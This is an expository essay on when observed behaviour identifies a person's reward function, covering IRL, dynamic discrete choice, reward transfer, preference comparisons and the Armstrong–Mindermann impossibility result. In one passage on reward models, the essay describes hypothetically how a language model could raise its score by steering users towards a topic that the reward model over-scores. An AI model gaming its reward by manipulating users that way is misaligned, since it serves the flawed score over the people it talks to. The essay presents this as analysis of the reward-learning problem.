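
The calculation has produced Tom's reward because he gets 0 from resting, the value set by convention. Maya gets 3 from resting in a clean kitchen, so setting this to 0 shifts her enjoyment of cleanliness into the reward for washing up.

The same thing happens in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), which considers farmers who choose each year between corn and soybeans, with this year's crop affecting next year's payoff. When the payoff of soybeans is set to 0, the estimated payoff of corn combines this year's advantage of corn over soybeans with a discounted term for how planting soybeans instead of corn this year changes next year's soybean payoff. The estimate therefore doesn't measure this year's profit margin alone.

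*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a convention only needs to fix a known weighted average of the rewards in each state. An anchor action puts all the weight on one action, and another common convention makes the rewards in each state add up to 0. In the two-state example, these conventions give different predictions of how often the person will move once moving from state 1 leads back to state 1. The prediction is 0.4 percent if the reward for staying is set to 0, 28 percent if the reward for moving is set to 0, and 23 percent if the rewards add up to 0.

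Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about behaviour in the original environment, because every policy that gives each action some chance has a matching reward with the anchor at 0. But Maya's behaviour in a new environment depends on her actual reward, which doesn't have the anchor at 0.

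The assumption is safest when there is a reason to choose that particular number. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading serialized fiction. A reader who quits gets nothing further from the series, so 0 is a plausible reward for quitting. *Efficient Inference* allows an observer to replace the assumption with data, if the observer has separately measured the average reward that some known policy earns in each state.

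### When the convention misleads

A convention is harmless if every reward that fits the record gives the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when this is so for nearly any change an economist might want to study. Maya and Tom show the main cases. The table gives the share of evenings on which each would wash up a dirty kitchen at λ = 1:

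| Change | Maya | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Resting earns an extra 1 | 43% | 43% |
| The reward for washing up a dirty kitchen halves | 75% | 64% |
| The flatmate moves in | 34% | 67% |

**Adding a fixed amount to a reward is safe.** The two reward functions differ by the same shaping term before and after the payment, and the transition probabilities haven't changed, so both functions still imply the same behaviour. Removing an action is safe for a similar reason, although extra conditions apply if some states disappear with it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume that the distribution of the hidden payoffs is known, including its scale. If λ is unknown, even the effect of a fixed payment is uncertain, as the example of paying Maya to rest showed.

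Changing a reward by a percentage usually isn't safe. Halving the reward for washing up a dirty kitchen raises it from −2 to −1 for Maya, who then washes up more often, but lowers it from 0.7 to 0.35 for Tom, who then washes up less often.

The same problem arises with subsidies for firms. An economist who observes when firms enter and leave a market cannot separately determine their fixed costs, their entry costs and the scrap value they recover on leaving, so economists commonly set one of these to 0. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a subsidy that cuts entry costs by a percentage. Wrongly setting fixed costs to 0 makes staying in the market look too profitable, so the estimated entry costs and scrap values must be too high to match the observed choices. The model then overestimates how much the subsidy increases entry and exit. Setting scrap value to 0 instead can make the estimated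 entry cost negative. Cutting a negative cost by a percentage makes entry less attractive, so the model can predict an effect in the wrong direction.

Changing the transition probabilities generally isn't safe either, as the flatmate example shows. Giving one group another group's preferences is also unsafe, except in special cases.

A study of American farmland shows both outcomes with real data. Scott (2013) modelled whether field owners plant crops, and set some of the costs of switching between land uses to 0 for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on the resale price of farmland, which they treated as a measure of the value function. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, choice frequencies leave only the value function undetermined. With the new data, Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected Scott's zeros, though their test depends on further assumptions about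 how land markets set prices. The models with and without the zeros predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But for a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a tax on fertiliser, they predicted responses in opposite directions.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can help where the frequencies alone don't. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that if one accepts the economist's formula for payoffs, the data determine most published predictions about changes in the volatility or long-run average of market conditions. But the formula must be correct, and even a correct formula with few unknowns may not be enough to determine the reward. Suppose an observer assumes that Maya's reward is the value of a clean kitchen minus the effort of washing up. The two observed frequencies are equal, and both give the same equation for these two unknowns,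 0.9 × cleanliness − effort = 0.7. Maya's values of 3 and 2 satisfy it, and so do Tom's values of 0 and −0.7.

In a game between several firms or people, each player's choices are part of everyone else's environment. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that, for this reason, the data may not determine the effects of adding a fixed amount to payoffs, even though they would for a person acting alone. Paying the flatmate to wash up, for instance, would change how often Maya finds a clean kitchen after resting, which would raise the same problem as the flatmate's arrival.

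Predicting behaviour correctly is also not enough to judge how well off a person is or by what percentage they gain. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* finds that the convention doesn't affect predicted market shares but generally does affect levels of welfare and percentage changes in it. When resting earns an extra 1, Maya and Tom respond identically, and each gains about 4.5 in total discounted value, starting from a clean kitchen. But Maya's value was 14 before the change and Tom's was 11, so hers rises by 32 percent and his by 41 percent.

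## What further observations settle: other environments, other discount rates, comparisons

While Maya and Tom each live alone, an observer cannot use any record of their evenings to tell them apart. But they react differently when the flatmate moves in, so an observer with records from before and after the move can work out which of the two reward functions a person has.

### Two records instead of one

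Suppose a soft-optimal person washes up on 67 percent of evenings before the flatmate arrives and on 34 percent afterwards, whether the kitchen is clean or dirty. At λ = 1, the gap in long-run value between washing up and resting has fallen from 0.7 to −0.65. Let e be the effort of washing up, and D the amount by which an evening in a clean kitchen is better than one in a dirty kitchen. Washing up used to raise the chance of a clean kitchen tomorrow by 100 percentage points and now raises it by 50, so

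- 0.9D − e = 0.7 before the move, and
- 0.45D − e = −0.65 after it.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.45D = 1.35, so D = 3 and e = 2, which are Maya's values. If the person had kept washing up on 67 percent of evenings, the same calculation would have given D = 0 and e = −0.7, which are Tom's.

Cao and colleagues state in general when this works. By their theorem about a single record, any two rewards that explain it differ by

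w(s) − γ × (expected w of the next state)

for some function w of the states. Now add a second record, from a person with the same reward but a discount factor γ̃ or different transition probabilities. Two rewards that explain this record as well must also differ by w̃(s) − γ̃ × (expected w̃ of the next state) for some function w̃. Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if the two expressions can agree for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. A constant w adds the same amount to every reward. So if the pair is value-distinguishing, either the two records together determine the reward up to an added constant, or no single reward explains both.

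The earlier example in which a person stays in one of two states or moves to the other shows that a change of discount factor can be enough. With γ = 0.9 in one record and 0.5 in the other, the expressions agree if

- 0.1w₁ = 0.5w̃₁ (stay in state 1),
- w₁ − 0.9w₂ = w̃₁ − 0.5w̃₂ (move from state 1),
- 0.1w₂ = 0.5w̃₂ (stay in state 2), and
- w₂ − 0.9w₁ = w̃₂ − 0.5w̃₁ (move from state 2).

The equations for staying make w̃ equal to 0.2w in both states. Putting this into either of the other equations gives w₁ = w₂, so w is constant and the pair is value-distinguishing.

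The two rewards that fitted the first record predict very different behaviour at γ = 0.5. Under the reward with v = (0, 0), the person still chooses to stay 80 percent of the time in state 1 and 50 percent in state 2. With v = (10, 0), the figures are 4.5 and 99 percent.

A known chance that the situation will end has the same effect as a lower discount factor, so it can stand in for a change in a person's patience, which an observer can't make. Suppose Maya learns that on any given day she has a 44 percent chance of moving out, after which the state of this kitchen won't matter to her. Her effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and she now washes up on 38 percent of evenings, while Tom would still do so on 67 percent. The observer needs to know both discount factors to do this calculation.

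### A test for the pair of environments

Value-distinguishing is awkward to check from its definition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its columns that are independent of each other. The matrix has one row for each state and action and one column for each value of w and w̃. For the kitchen without and with the flatmate, it is:

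| State and action | w(clean) | w(dirty) | w̃(clean) | w̃(dirty) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, wash up | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clean, rest | 1 | −0.9 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Dirty, wash up | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Dirty, rest | 0 | 0.1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

The two w columns have the same sum as the two w̃ columns, which reflects the freedom to add a constant to the reward. The columns have no other linear dependency, so the rank is 3. With S states, two records determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2S − 1.

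Most pairs of environments seem to meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. If the records differ only in the discount factor, the actions must differ enough in where they lead. The exact condition is that the stacked differences between the actions' transition matrices have rank S − 1.

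In some environments, the observer can't identify the reward however many records they collect. Suppose the state includes the weather, which Maya can't influence. A bonus for sunny evenings adds the same amount to every action open to her, so it never changes what she chooses. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if some part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the person's actions. This is common in economics, where firms face demand and prices that they don't control. The observer can predict what Maya does in her kitchen without knowing the bonus, but would need to know it to predict whether she would choose a sunny city over a rainy one.

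### Environments that are too similar

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it can hold even when the second environment is almost useless. Suppose the flatmate washes up on a fraction p of the evenings when Maya rests. The flatmate's arrival lowers the gap between washing up and resting by 0.9pD, so the observer estimates D by dividing the observed drop in that gap by 0.9p. The rank condition holds for any p above 0, however small.

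If the observer's estimate of the new washing frequency is wrong by two percentage points, the gap is wrong by about 0.09. The estimate of D is then wrong by 0.2 if p is 0.5, but by 5 if p is 0.02, so in the second case the observer could conclude that Maya prefers a dirty kitchen. With p = 0.02, matching the accuracy at p = 0.5 would take about 625 times as many evenings.

Cao and colleagues point out that the stability of their result depends on this kind of magnification, which the singular values of the matrix measure. An observer who estimates the transition probabilities can also find full rank by accident, because tiny errors can make dependent columns look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth, the second-smallest singular value must exceed ε√(2A) times the larger discount factor, where A is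 the number of actions.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme example in which a person's reward is hard to distinguish from its exact opposite. The person receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, their actions have no effect on where they go next. In another, one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by β, and no other choice has any effect. The rank condition holds for any β above 0, but when β is small, the person has little reason to choose one action over another. With β = 0.01, they choose the action that makes staying in state 0 more likely about 49.8 percent of the time. If the reward in state 1 were −1 instead, they would choose it about 50.2 percent of the time. It would take roughly 190,000 observed choices in state 0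 to tell the two rewards apart reliably.

The error becomes serious if a machine uses the reversed reward where actions have large effects. Suppose that in state 1 it can either stay or leave for state 0. At a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal machine leaves 34 percent of the time with the true reward and 64 percent of the time with the reversed one.

### Letting the observer design the environment

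The best remedy for weak variation is to choose the environments deliberately. Amin and Singh study an observer who can give a perfectly optimal person any transition probabilities at all, when the reward depends only on the state. Their method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states and, within each pair, lets the person either stay or move to the other state. The choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can contain all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates for best state, so ten environments are enough to find the best of 1,000 states. Another ten find the worst.
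2. Measure all the others against these two. In each remaining state, the person can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, a person who is indifferent between the two options must be in a state with reward 1 − α. The observer adjusts α for each state, halving the range of possible rewards with every new environment. After seven environments, every reward is known to within 0.01.

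That makes 27 environments for 1,000 states, and the number grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy. The observer can measure the relative strength of the person's preferences by varying the odds until the choice flips. Optimal choices in one fixed environment don't show this. The reward's scale and an added constant remain undetermined.

Few observers could offer a real person the option of staying permanently in the worst state of their life. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who has a limited list of environments and always picks the one that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the feasible reward set. This rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of the reduction that the best strategy guarantees with n environments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

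In one experiment, an observer tried to infer the rewards of a simulated agent in a ten-by-ten maze whose walls the observer could move. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule tested gave an error of more than 5 for some square. From one maze, the observer can't tell, for instance, whether an agent that passes through a square on its way to a prize also likes that square. A machine that shares an environment with a person could make similarly informative changes to it while helping them.

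### Replacing a record with an assumption

If no second record is available, an assumption about the form of the reward may take its place. One common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Tonight's reward is then the same for every action, so the frequencies directly reveal the differences in tomorrow's expected value:

λ log [π(a | s) ÷ π(b | s)] = γ × (expected v after a − expected v after b)

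If these equations have no solution, the observer learns that the assumption is false. In the two-state example, the person in state 1 stays there 80 percent of the time, which implies that v₁ exceeds v₂ by 1.54. But in state 2 the person is equally likely to stay or move, which implies that v₁ and v₂ are equal, so no state-only reward can explain the behavior in both states.

Cao and colleagues show that a solution, if one exists, is unique up to an added constant whenever constant functions are the only ones whose expected value at the next step is the same for every action. Rolland and colleagues note that this is also the condition under which two records that differ only in the discount factor are enough.

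Suppose each action has only one possible outcome, and call two states linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The observer can then identify a state-only reward if and only if chains of such links connect all the states. This condition fails for a nurse who always alternates between day and night shifts. Adding c to the reward of every day shift and subtracting c/γ from that of every night shift would never change what the nurse does. Fu and colleagues' guarantee for their four-legged robot depends on a similar condition. Cao and colleagues found that condition imprecise about which actions must be available, and extended the result to environments with random outcomes.

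Maya's behaviour shows the danger of relying on the test. She washes up equally often in both kitchens, so a state-only reward fits her behaviour perfectly. This reward makes a clean kitchen worth 0.78 more than a dirty one and treats washing up as effortless. It predicts that she will wash up on 59 percent of evenings after the flatmate moves in, but she actually does so on 34 percent.

Another useful assumption is that the reward stays the same over time while the person approaches a known end. Suppose Maya will move out after two evenings and won't care about the kitchen afterwards. On the last evening, washing up brings her only an effort penalty of 2, so she does it 12 percent of the time. On the first evening she can still look forward to a clean kitchen, so she washes up 67 percent of the time. We can infer the effort penalty from the last evening, and then the value of a clean kitchen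 from the first. Tom would wash up with probability 67 percent on both evenings.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* established a result of this kind for soft-optimal people in environments without chance, with nothing at stake after the end. Cao and colleagues extended it to random outcomes and any known final reward. They require two properties of the environment:

- From the starting state, there is some number of steps after which the person could be in any of the states.
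- The available sequences of actions differ enough in how much time the person can expect to spend in each state. Precisely, the discounted expected times must vary in as many independent ways as there are states.

The record determines the reward up to an added constant when both properties hold, but not when only the first does. In an environment without chance, if the person can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state from it in at most d steps, any horizon of at least d + 1 steps is long enough. A clean kitchen meets this condition with d = 1, which is why two evenings were enough for Maya. The example of the nurse on alternating shifts fails here too.

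If the reward can change from one step to the next, all of the ambiguity returns. People's rewards may well change this way when something is about to end. For example, a tenant might scrub the kitchen on her last night to get her deposit back, and the observer would mistake this for a lasting enjoyment of cleaning.

### Predicting behaviour without finding the reward

Knowing the reward up to a constant is enough to predict behaviour in any environment, but predicting it in one particular environment may require less. Rolland and colleagues consider records from two environments and a prediction for a third. If a record from the third would rule out no further rewards, every reward that fits the first two records also gives the right behaviour in the third. They express this condition as another comparison of ranks and prove that it is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

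Rolland and colleagues tested it on a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward requires a rank of 799, but two records with different levels of volatility gave only 552. The records were still enough to predict the firm's investment at a volatility at least 15 times higher than in either one. To recover the reward, they had to assume that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. With that assumption, the two records determined the weights exactly.

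With real data, the observer never knows the person's policy exactly, so perfect transfer is too much to ask. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if optimising it loses at most ε of the person's true objective in each of them. That objective includes the entropy bonus of a soft-optimal person. They had shown in 2023 that perfect transfer to every environment in a region, however small, requires knowing the reward up to a constant. Allowing a loss of ε makes two kinds of guarantee possible:

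- Records from a single environment allow transfer to environments that are close enough to it.
- Records from two sufficiently different environments allow transfer to any environment.

In the kitchen example, a small change to the environment causes only a small prediction error. If the flatmate washes up on 2 percent of the evenings when Maya rests, Maya's frequency falls from 66.8 to 65.6 percent. An observer who wrongly attributes Tom's reward to her will predict 66.8 percent, which is 1.2 percentage points too high.

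In each environment, the changes to the reward that an observer can't detect form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by the angles between their subspaces. Adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in both environments, so the subspaces always share that direction. If they nearly share another direction, a small error in the estimated behaviour can correspond to a large error in the reward. Given K records, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm finds a reward under which every person's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal, in a number of steps proportional to K²/ε̂². The smaller the angles, the smaller ε̂ must be to recover the reward accurately.

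A separate difficulty is statistical. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has demonstrations from a source environment but only a record of where actions lead in a target environment. The obvious method estimates the reward from the demonstrations and plans for the target as if that estimate were correct, so any error in fitting the source data directly affects the target calculation. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of that error. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities of the two environments remain.

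The bound on the squared error of the estimated action values is the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√n₁ and the other to 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of transitions recorded in the source and target environments. The bound on regret is proportional to the square root of that sum, so halving it takes 16 times as much data from each environment. The regret bound is larger when the person looks further ahead or when the data seldom cover the situations that matter in the target.

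Hao and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint method cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the resulting treatment policy hardly improved, with its regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

The reward remains ambiguous despite these guarantees. Hao and colleagues first choose one reward by convention and measure all errors relative to it. In the simulation, they do this by fixing the reward of giving no treatment. If an observer of Maya set her reward for resting to 0, both methods would converge on Tom's reward and mispredict her behaviour with the flatmate, however much data the observer collected.

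### Asking for comparisons

Observers can also ask people which of two sequences of events they prefer. In the usual model, which resembles the soft-optimal human, the person prefers the first sequence with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)/λ)), where G₁ and G₂ are the total discounted rewards of the two sequences. With enough answers and a known λ, the observer learns G₁ − G₂.

What the answers reveal about the reward depends on where the sequences end. Suppose the observer asks about a single evening that starts in a clean kitchen. Maya prefers resting, by 3 to 1, and Tom prefers washing up, by 0.7 to 0, so their answers distinguish them. If the sequences instead continue forever, and the choice is between always washing up and resting once and then always washing up, both prefer always washing up, by 0.7.

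Comparing endless sequences from the same starting state cannot distinguish Maya from Tom, because shaping changes the total of every such sequence by the same amount. Shaping is the only difference that such comparisons cannot reveal. If two rewards agree on all of these comparisons, the difference between them must have the same total, h(s), along every continuation from a given state s. The rewards then differ by h(s) − γh(next state) on each transition, which is potential shaping with Φ = −h.

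Short sequences remove this freedom only if people judge them by the rewards they contain. Maya might mark down a clip of someone resting because the kitchen is dirty at the end. Her answer would then include the value of the final state, and the observer would face the same ambiguity as in her behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues provide a way to compare sources of data by the changes to the reward that they leave undetected. In the table, λ is known, and clips are judged only by the rewards they contain:

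| Data, without limit | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
| --- | --- |
| Choices of an optimal person in one environment | Shaping, rescaling, any change in the size of the losses from inferior actions, and moving reward between an action's possible next states |
| Choices of a soft-optimal person in one environment | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states |
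| Noisy comparisons of endless sequences from one starting state | Shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of the same length | Adding a constant |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of different lengths | None |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | Rescaling, and sometimes changes in the relative sizes of rewards |

In every row, rewards for transitions that never occur also remain undetermined. The last row leaves more of the reward undetermined than the two above it because the frequency of noisy answers reveals the strength of a preference, and error-free answers do not.

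Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from a data source inherits its ambiguity, so a better algorithm can't make up for a record of behaviour that is too ambiguous. Comparisons of endless sequences leave shaping undetermined, but they help with transfer because they constrain the reward on each transition. The result remains valid if the transition probabilities change, provided no new transitions become possible. The flatmate introduces a new transition, from resting to a clean kitchen, so the observer would have to ask about that one too.

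Kim, Zhang and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*. They start with the inequalities that make the observed behaviour optimal and add one for each comparison, requiring the preferred sequence to have the higher total reward. This method doesn't depend on a particular model of noise in the answers. If the added inequalities are strict, they can also eliminate the constant reward, which demonstrations from an optimal person never do.

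Developers of language models train reward models on such comparisons. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. The reward model learns a score r(x, y) such that the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) predicts the choice. Adding any number f(x) to the scores of all responses to the same prompt leaves every difference unchanged. The data therefore leave one number undetermined for each prompt, just as a record of behaviour does for each state.

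This freedom is harmless when a developer uses the scores to choose between responses to a given prompt, but not when the developer compares scores across prompts. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a piece of code doesn't show that the poem is better, and a fixed cutoff for acceptable responses could be strict for some prompts and lenient for others.

This ambiguity is more serious in conversations, because each response influences the user's next message. Suppose a reward model adds 5 to the score of every response to an arithmetic question. No comparison of two responses to the same message would reveal this. But a language model trained to maximise the total score over a conversation can raise that total by steering users towards arithmetic. Comparisons of whole conversations with the same opening would expose the problem, because people would also be judging the change of subject.

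### Whether the reward stays the same

All the methods that combine records assume that the same reward produced each one. But different people may want different things. For example, Maya washes up on 67 percent of her evenings alone, and Tom does so on 67 percent of his evenings with the flatmate. If an observer combined these two records, Tom's reward would explain both perfectly. Rolland and colleagues suggest that the records could instead come from one person whose environment changes over time.

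We can sometimes tell from the data that the assumption is false. Two records with S states and A actions provide 2S(A − 1) independent frequencies, but a reward has only SA − 1 unknowns apart from the constant. If the pair is value-distinguishing, the frequencies must therefore satisfy S(A − 2) + 1 restrictions if one reward explains both records. Rolland and colleagues' random environments, with 18 states and five actions, would have 55 such restrictions. The only one in Maya's kitchen is that the flatmate's arrival must change the gap between washing up and resting by the same amount whether the kitchen is clean or dirty.

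A change in reward can easily satisfy that restriction. Suppose Maya resents washing up when someone else could do it, so the flatmate's arrival raises her effort from 2 to 2.5. She then washes up on 24 percent of evenings, in either state. An observer who assumes a fixed reward will find one that fits both records perfectly, with an effort of 3.0 and a clean kitchen worth 4.1 more than a dirty one. Both numbers are too high because the observer attributes all the change in her behaviour to the change in the environment.

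The experiments by Rolland and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Hao and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because they all use simulated decision-makers with a fixed reward. The field experiment that Todd and Wolpin analysed is better evidence. Their model of the control group's preferences could not have predicted the treatment group's behaviour so well if the treatment had greatly changed what people wanted. But other changes, such as a new flatmate, may affect people differently.

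A third record makes the test stronger. Suppose the flatmate starts washing up every time Maya rests, so that the kitchen is always clean the next day. The observer's fitted reward predicts that Maya will wash up on 4.7 percent of evenings, but with her actual effort of 2.5 she does so on 7.6 percent. The observer can then discard the record from before the flatmate arrived and compare the two made since, because Maya's reward is the same in both. From those two, the observer correctly infers an effort of 2.5 and a clean kitchen worth 3 more than a dirty one.

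## Why preferences cannot be separated from errors without assumptions

So far the observer has known how Maya's choices depend on her reward, and still could not always tell her apart from Tom. Nobody knows this about a real person. People misjudge probabilities, give in to temptation and run out of patience in systematic ways that random noise doesn't capture. An observer who doesn't know a person's errors in advance has to infer both the errors and the reward from the same behaviour.

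### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). To isolate the problem, they assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly.

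Suppose that Maya washes up every evening. These four pairs all fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine would do if it optimised this reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes the action with the highest long-run value | Maya's | Keep the kitchen clean |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest long-run value | Maya's, with every sign reversed | Leave the kitchen dirty |
| Indifferent: washes up whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
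| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward tonight | 1 for washing up, 0 for resting | Wash up for its own sake |

If the observer doesn't know Maya's planner, her behaviour rules out no reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour, washing up every evening. When the observer knew the planner, the remaining candidates at least had something in common, such as the gap of 0.7 between washing up and resting.

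Observing the person in more environments doesn't help either. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the person's actions unchanged in every environment, so the anti-rational person in the table starts resting when the flatmate moves in, as Maya does. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about a machine that has no information about the true reward. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

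### Why simplicity does not help

Few people would believe that Maya hates clean kitchens and always does the opposite of what she wants. It seems a contrived explanation, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann examine whether that works here. They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument runs as follows:

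1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Adding one short instruction to its program, "apply the planner to the reward", gives a program for the person's policy. So the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Adding a few instructions to a program for the policy gives the indifferent pair (return this policy, whatever the reward) or the greedy pair (give 1 to whatever this policy does). So these pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
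3. The indifferent and greedy pairs are therefore within a few instructions of the simplest pair that fits.
4. Reversing two signs also takes only a few instructions, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the indifferent one. A pair that matches our judgement of a person must include the exact strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to encode this effect as an error, including how its size varies between goods. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as an error, so the policy alone can't determine which behaviour is an error.

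Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability. If the true pair were 20 bits longer than the indifferent one, it would start out about a million times less probable. More evidence about behaviour would not change this ratio, because the two pairs predict the same behaviour.

The claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture, and the least secure part of the argument. The shortest program for Maya's behaviour may work by applying her biases to her goals, in which case the true pair would also be among the simplest. Even then, the indifferent and greedy pairs would be only a few instructions longer, and the reversed pair would be about as simple as the true one.

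The argument also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair needs a very long program. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. In most applications of Occam's razor, enough data outweighs this constant. Here no amount of data can distinguish between the pairs, so the choice of language can decide the result. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the few instructions their argument uses are short, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. Choosing a language with short words for wanting and for making a mistake, because it suits describing people, would build in the missing assumption.

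Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still doesn't let simplicity separate preferences from errors. The indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy itself, because its planner doesn't use the reward.

### Assumptions from outside

The observer therefore needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People evidently have such beliefs, since they often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, and by the theorem they can't have learned to do this from behaviour alone.

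Paul Christiano had raised a similar problem in 2015, in the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers a machine that infers its user's preferences from what the user says and does, then tries to improve the world according to them. In the "easy" version of the problem, the machine has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. The problem is still hard because the machine has to find a better policy than the one it is learning from. To do better than Maya, it must know which of her actions are mistakes. Machine learning normally improves a model by testing its predictions, but a model that treats an action as a mistake can predict it just as well as one that treats it as reflecting a preference.

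One response is to assume a specific kind of error. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan only part of the way ahead, act, and then plan again. A machine with this model can infer someone's goal even from an attempt that fails. However, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in 2017 that IRL can perform arbitrarily badly if it assumes the wrong kind of error.

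Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Their two methods need different assumptions, though both assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the person's planner from tasks in which the reward is known, and then uses this planner to infer the rewards in other tasks.
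- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated decision-maker moving around a 14-by-14 grid. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and half of them also acted with random noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine obtained when it planned with the inferred reward:

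| Assumption about the decision-maker | Average share of maximum reward |
| --- | --- |
| Perfectly optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Without the assumption of near-optimality, the network inferred rewards that were almost useless, and far worse than those inferred by the version that started from optimal planning. Yet it was better at predicting the optimal decision-maker's actions on new maps, with 72 percent correct against 64 percent.

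Learning the planner also introduces error, because a neural network plans only approximately. When the decision-maker was optimal, an exact planning algorithm obtained 98.1 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning. But the exact algorithm obtained only 8.7 percent when the same decision-maker acted with random noise, so its advantage depends on knowing the type of decision-maker in advance.

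Known rewards are easy to obtain in a game, where the designer sets the score. For most other human behavior, someone would first have to establish what people wanted, which is the original problem. It is also doubtful that people plan the same way in different tasks. Shah and colleagues, who assume this, call the assumption strong because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks.

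### Harmless and harmful mistakes

Every model of a person will be wrong in some way, so it matters which of its errors lead to errors in the inferred reward. Skalse derives necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inference goes wrong. Skalse evaluates the inferred reward both by whether it is equivalent to the true one and by its numerical distance from it.

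A wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, so it is harmless unless someone compares that reward with one of known size, such as a payment.

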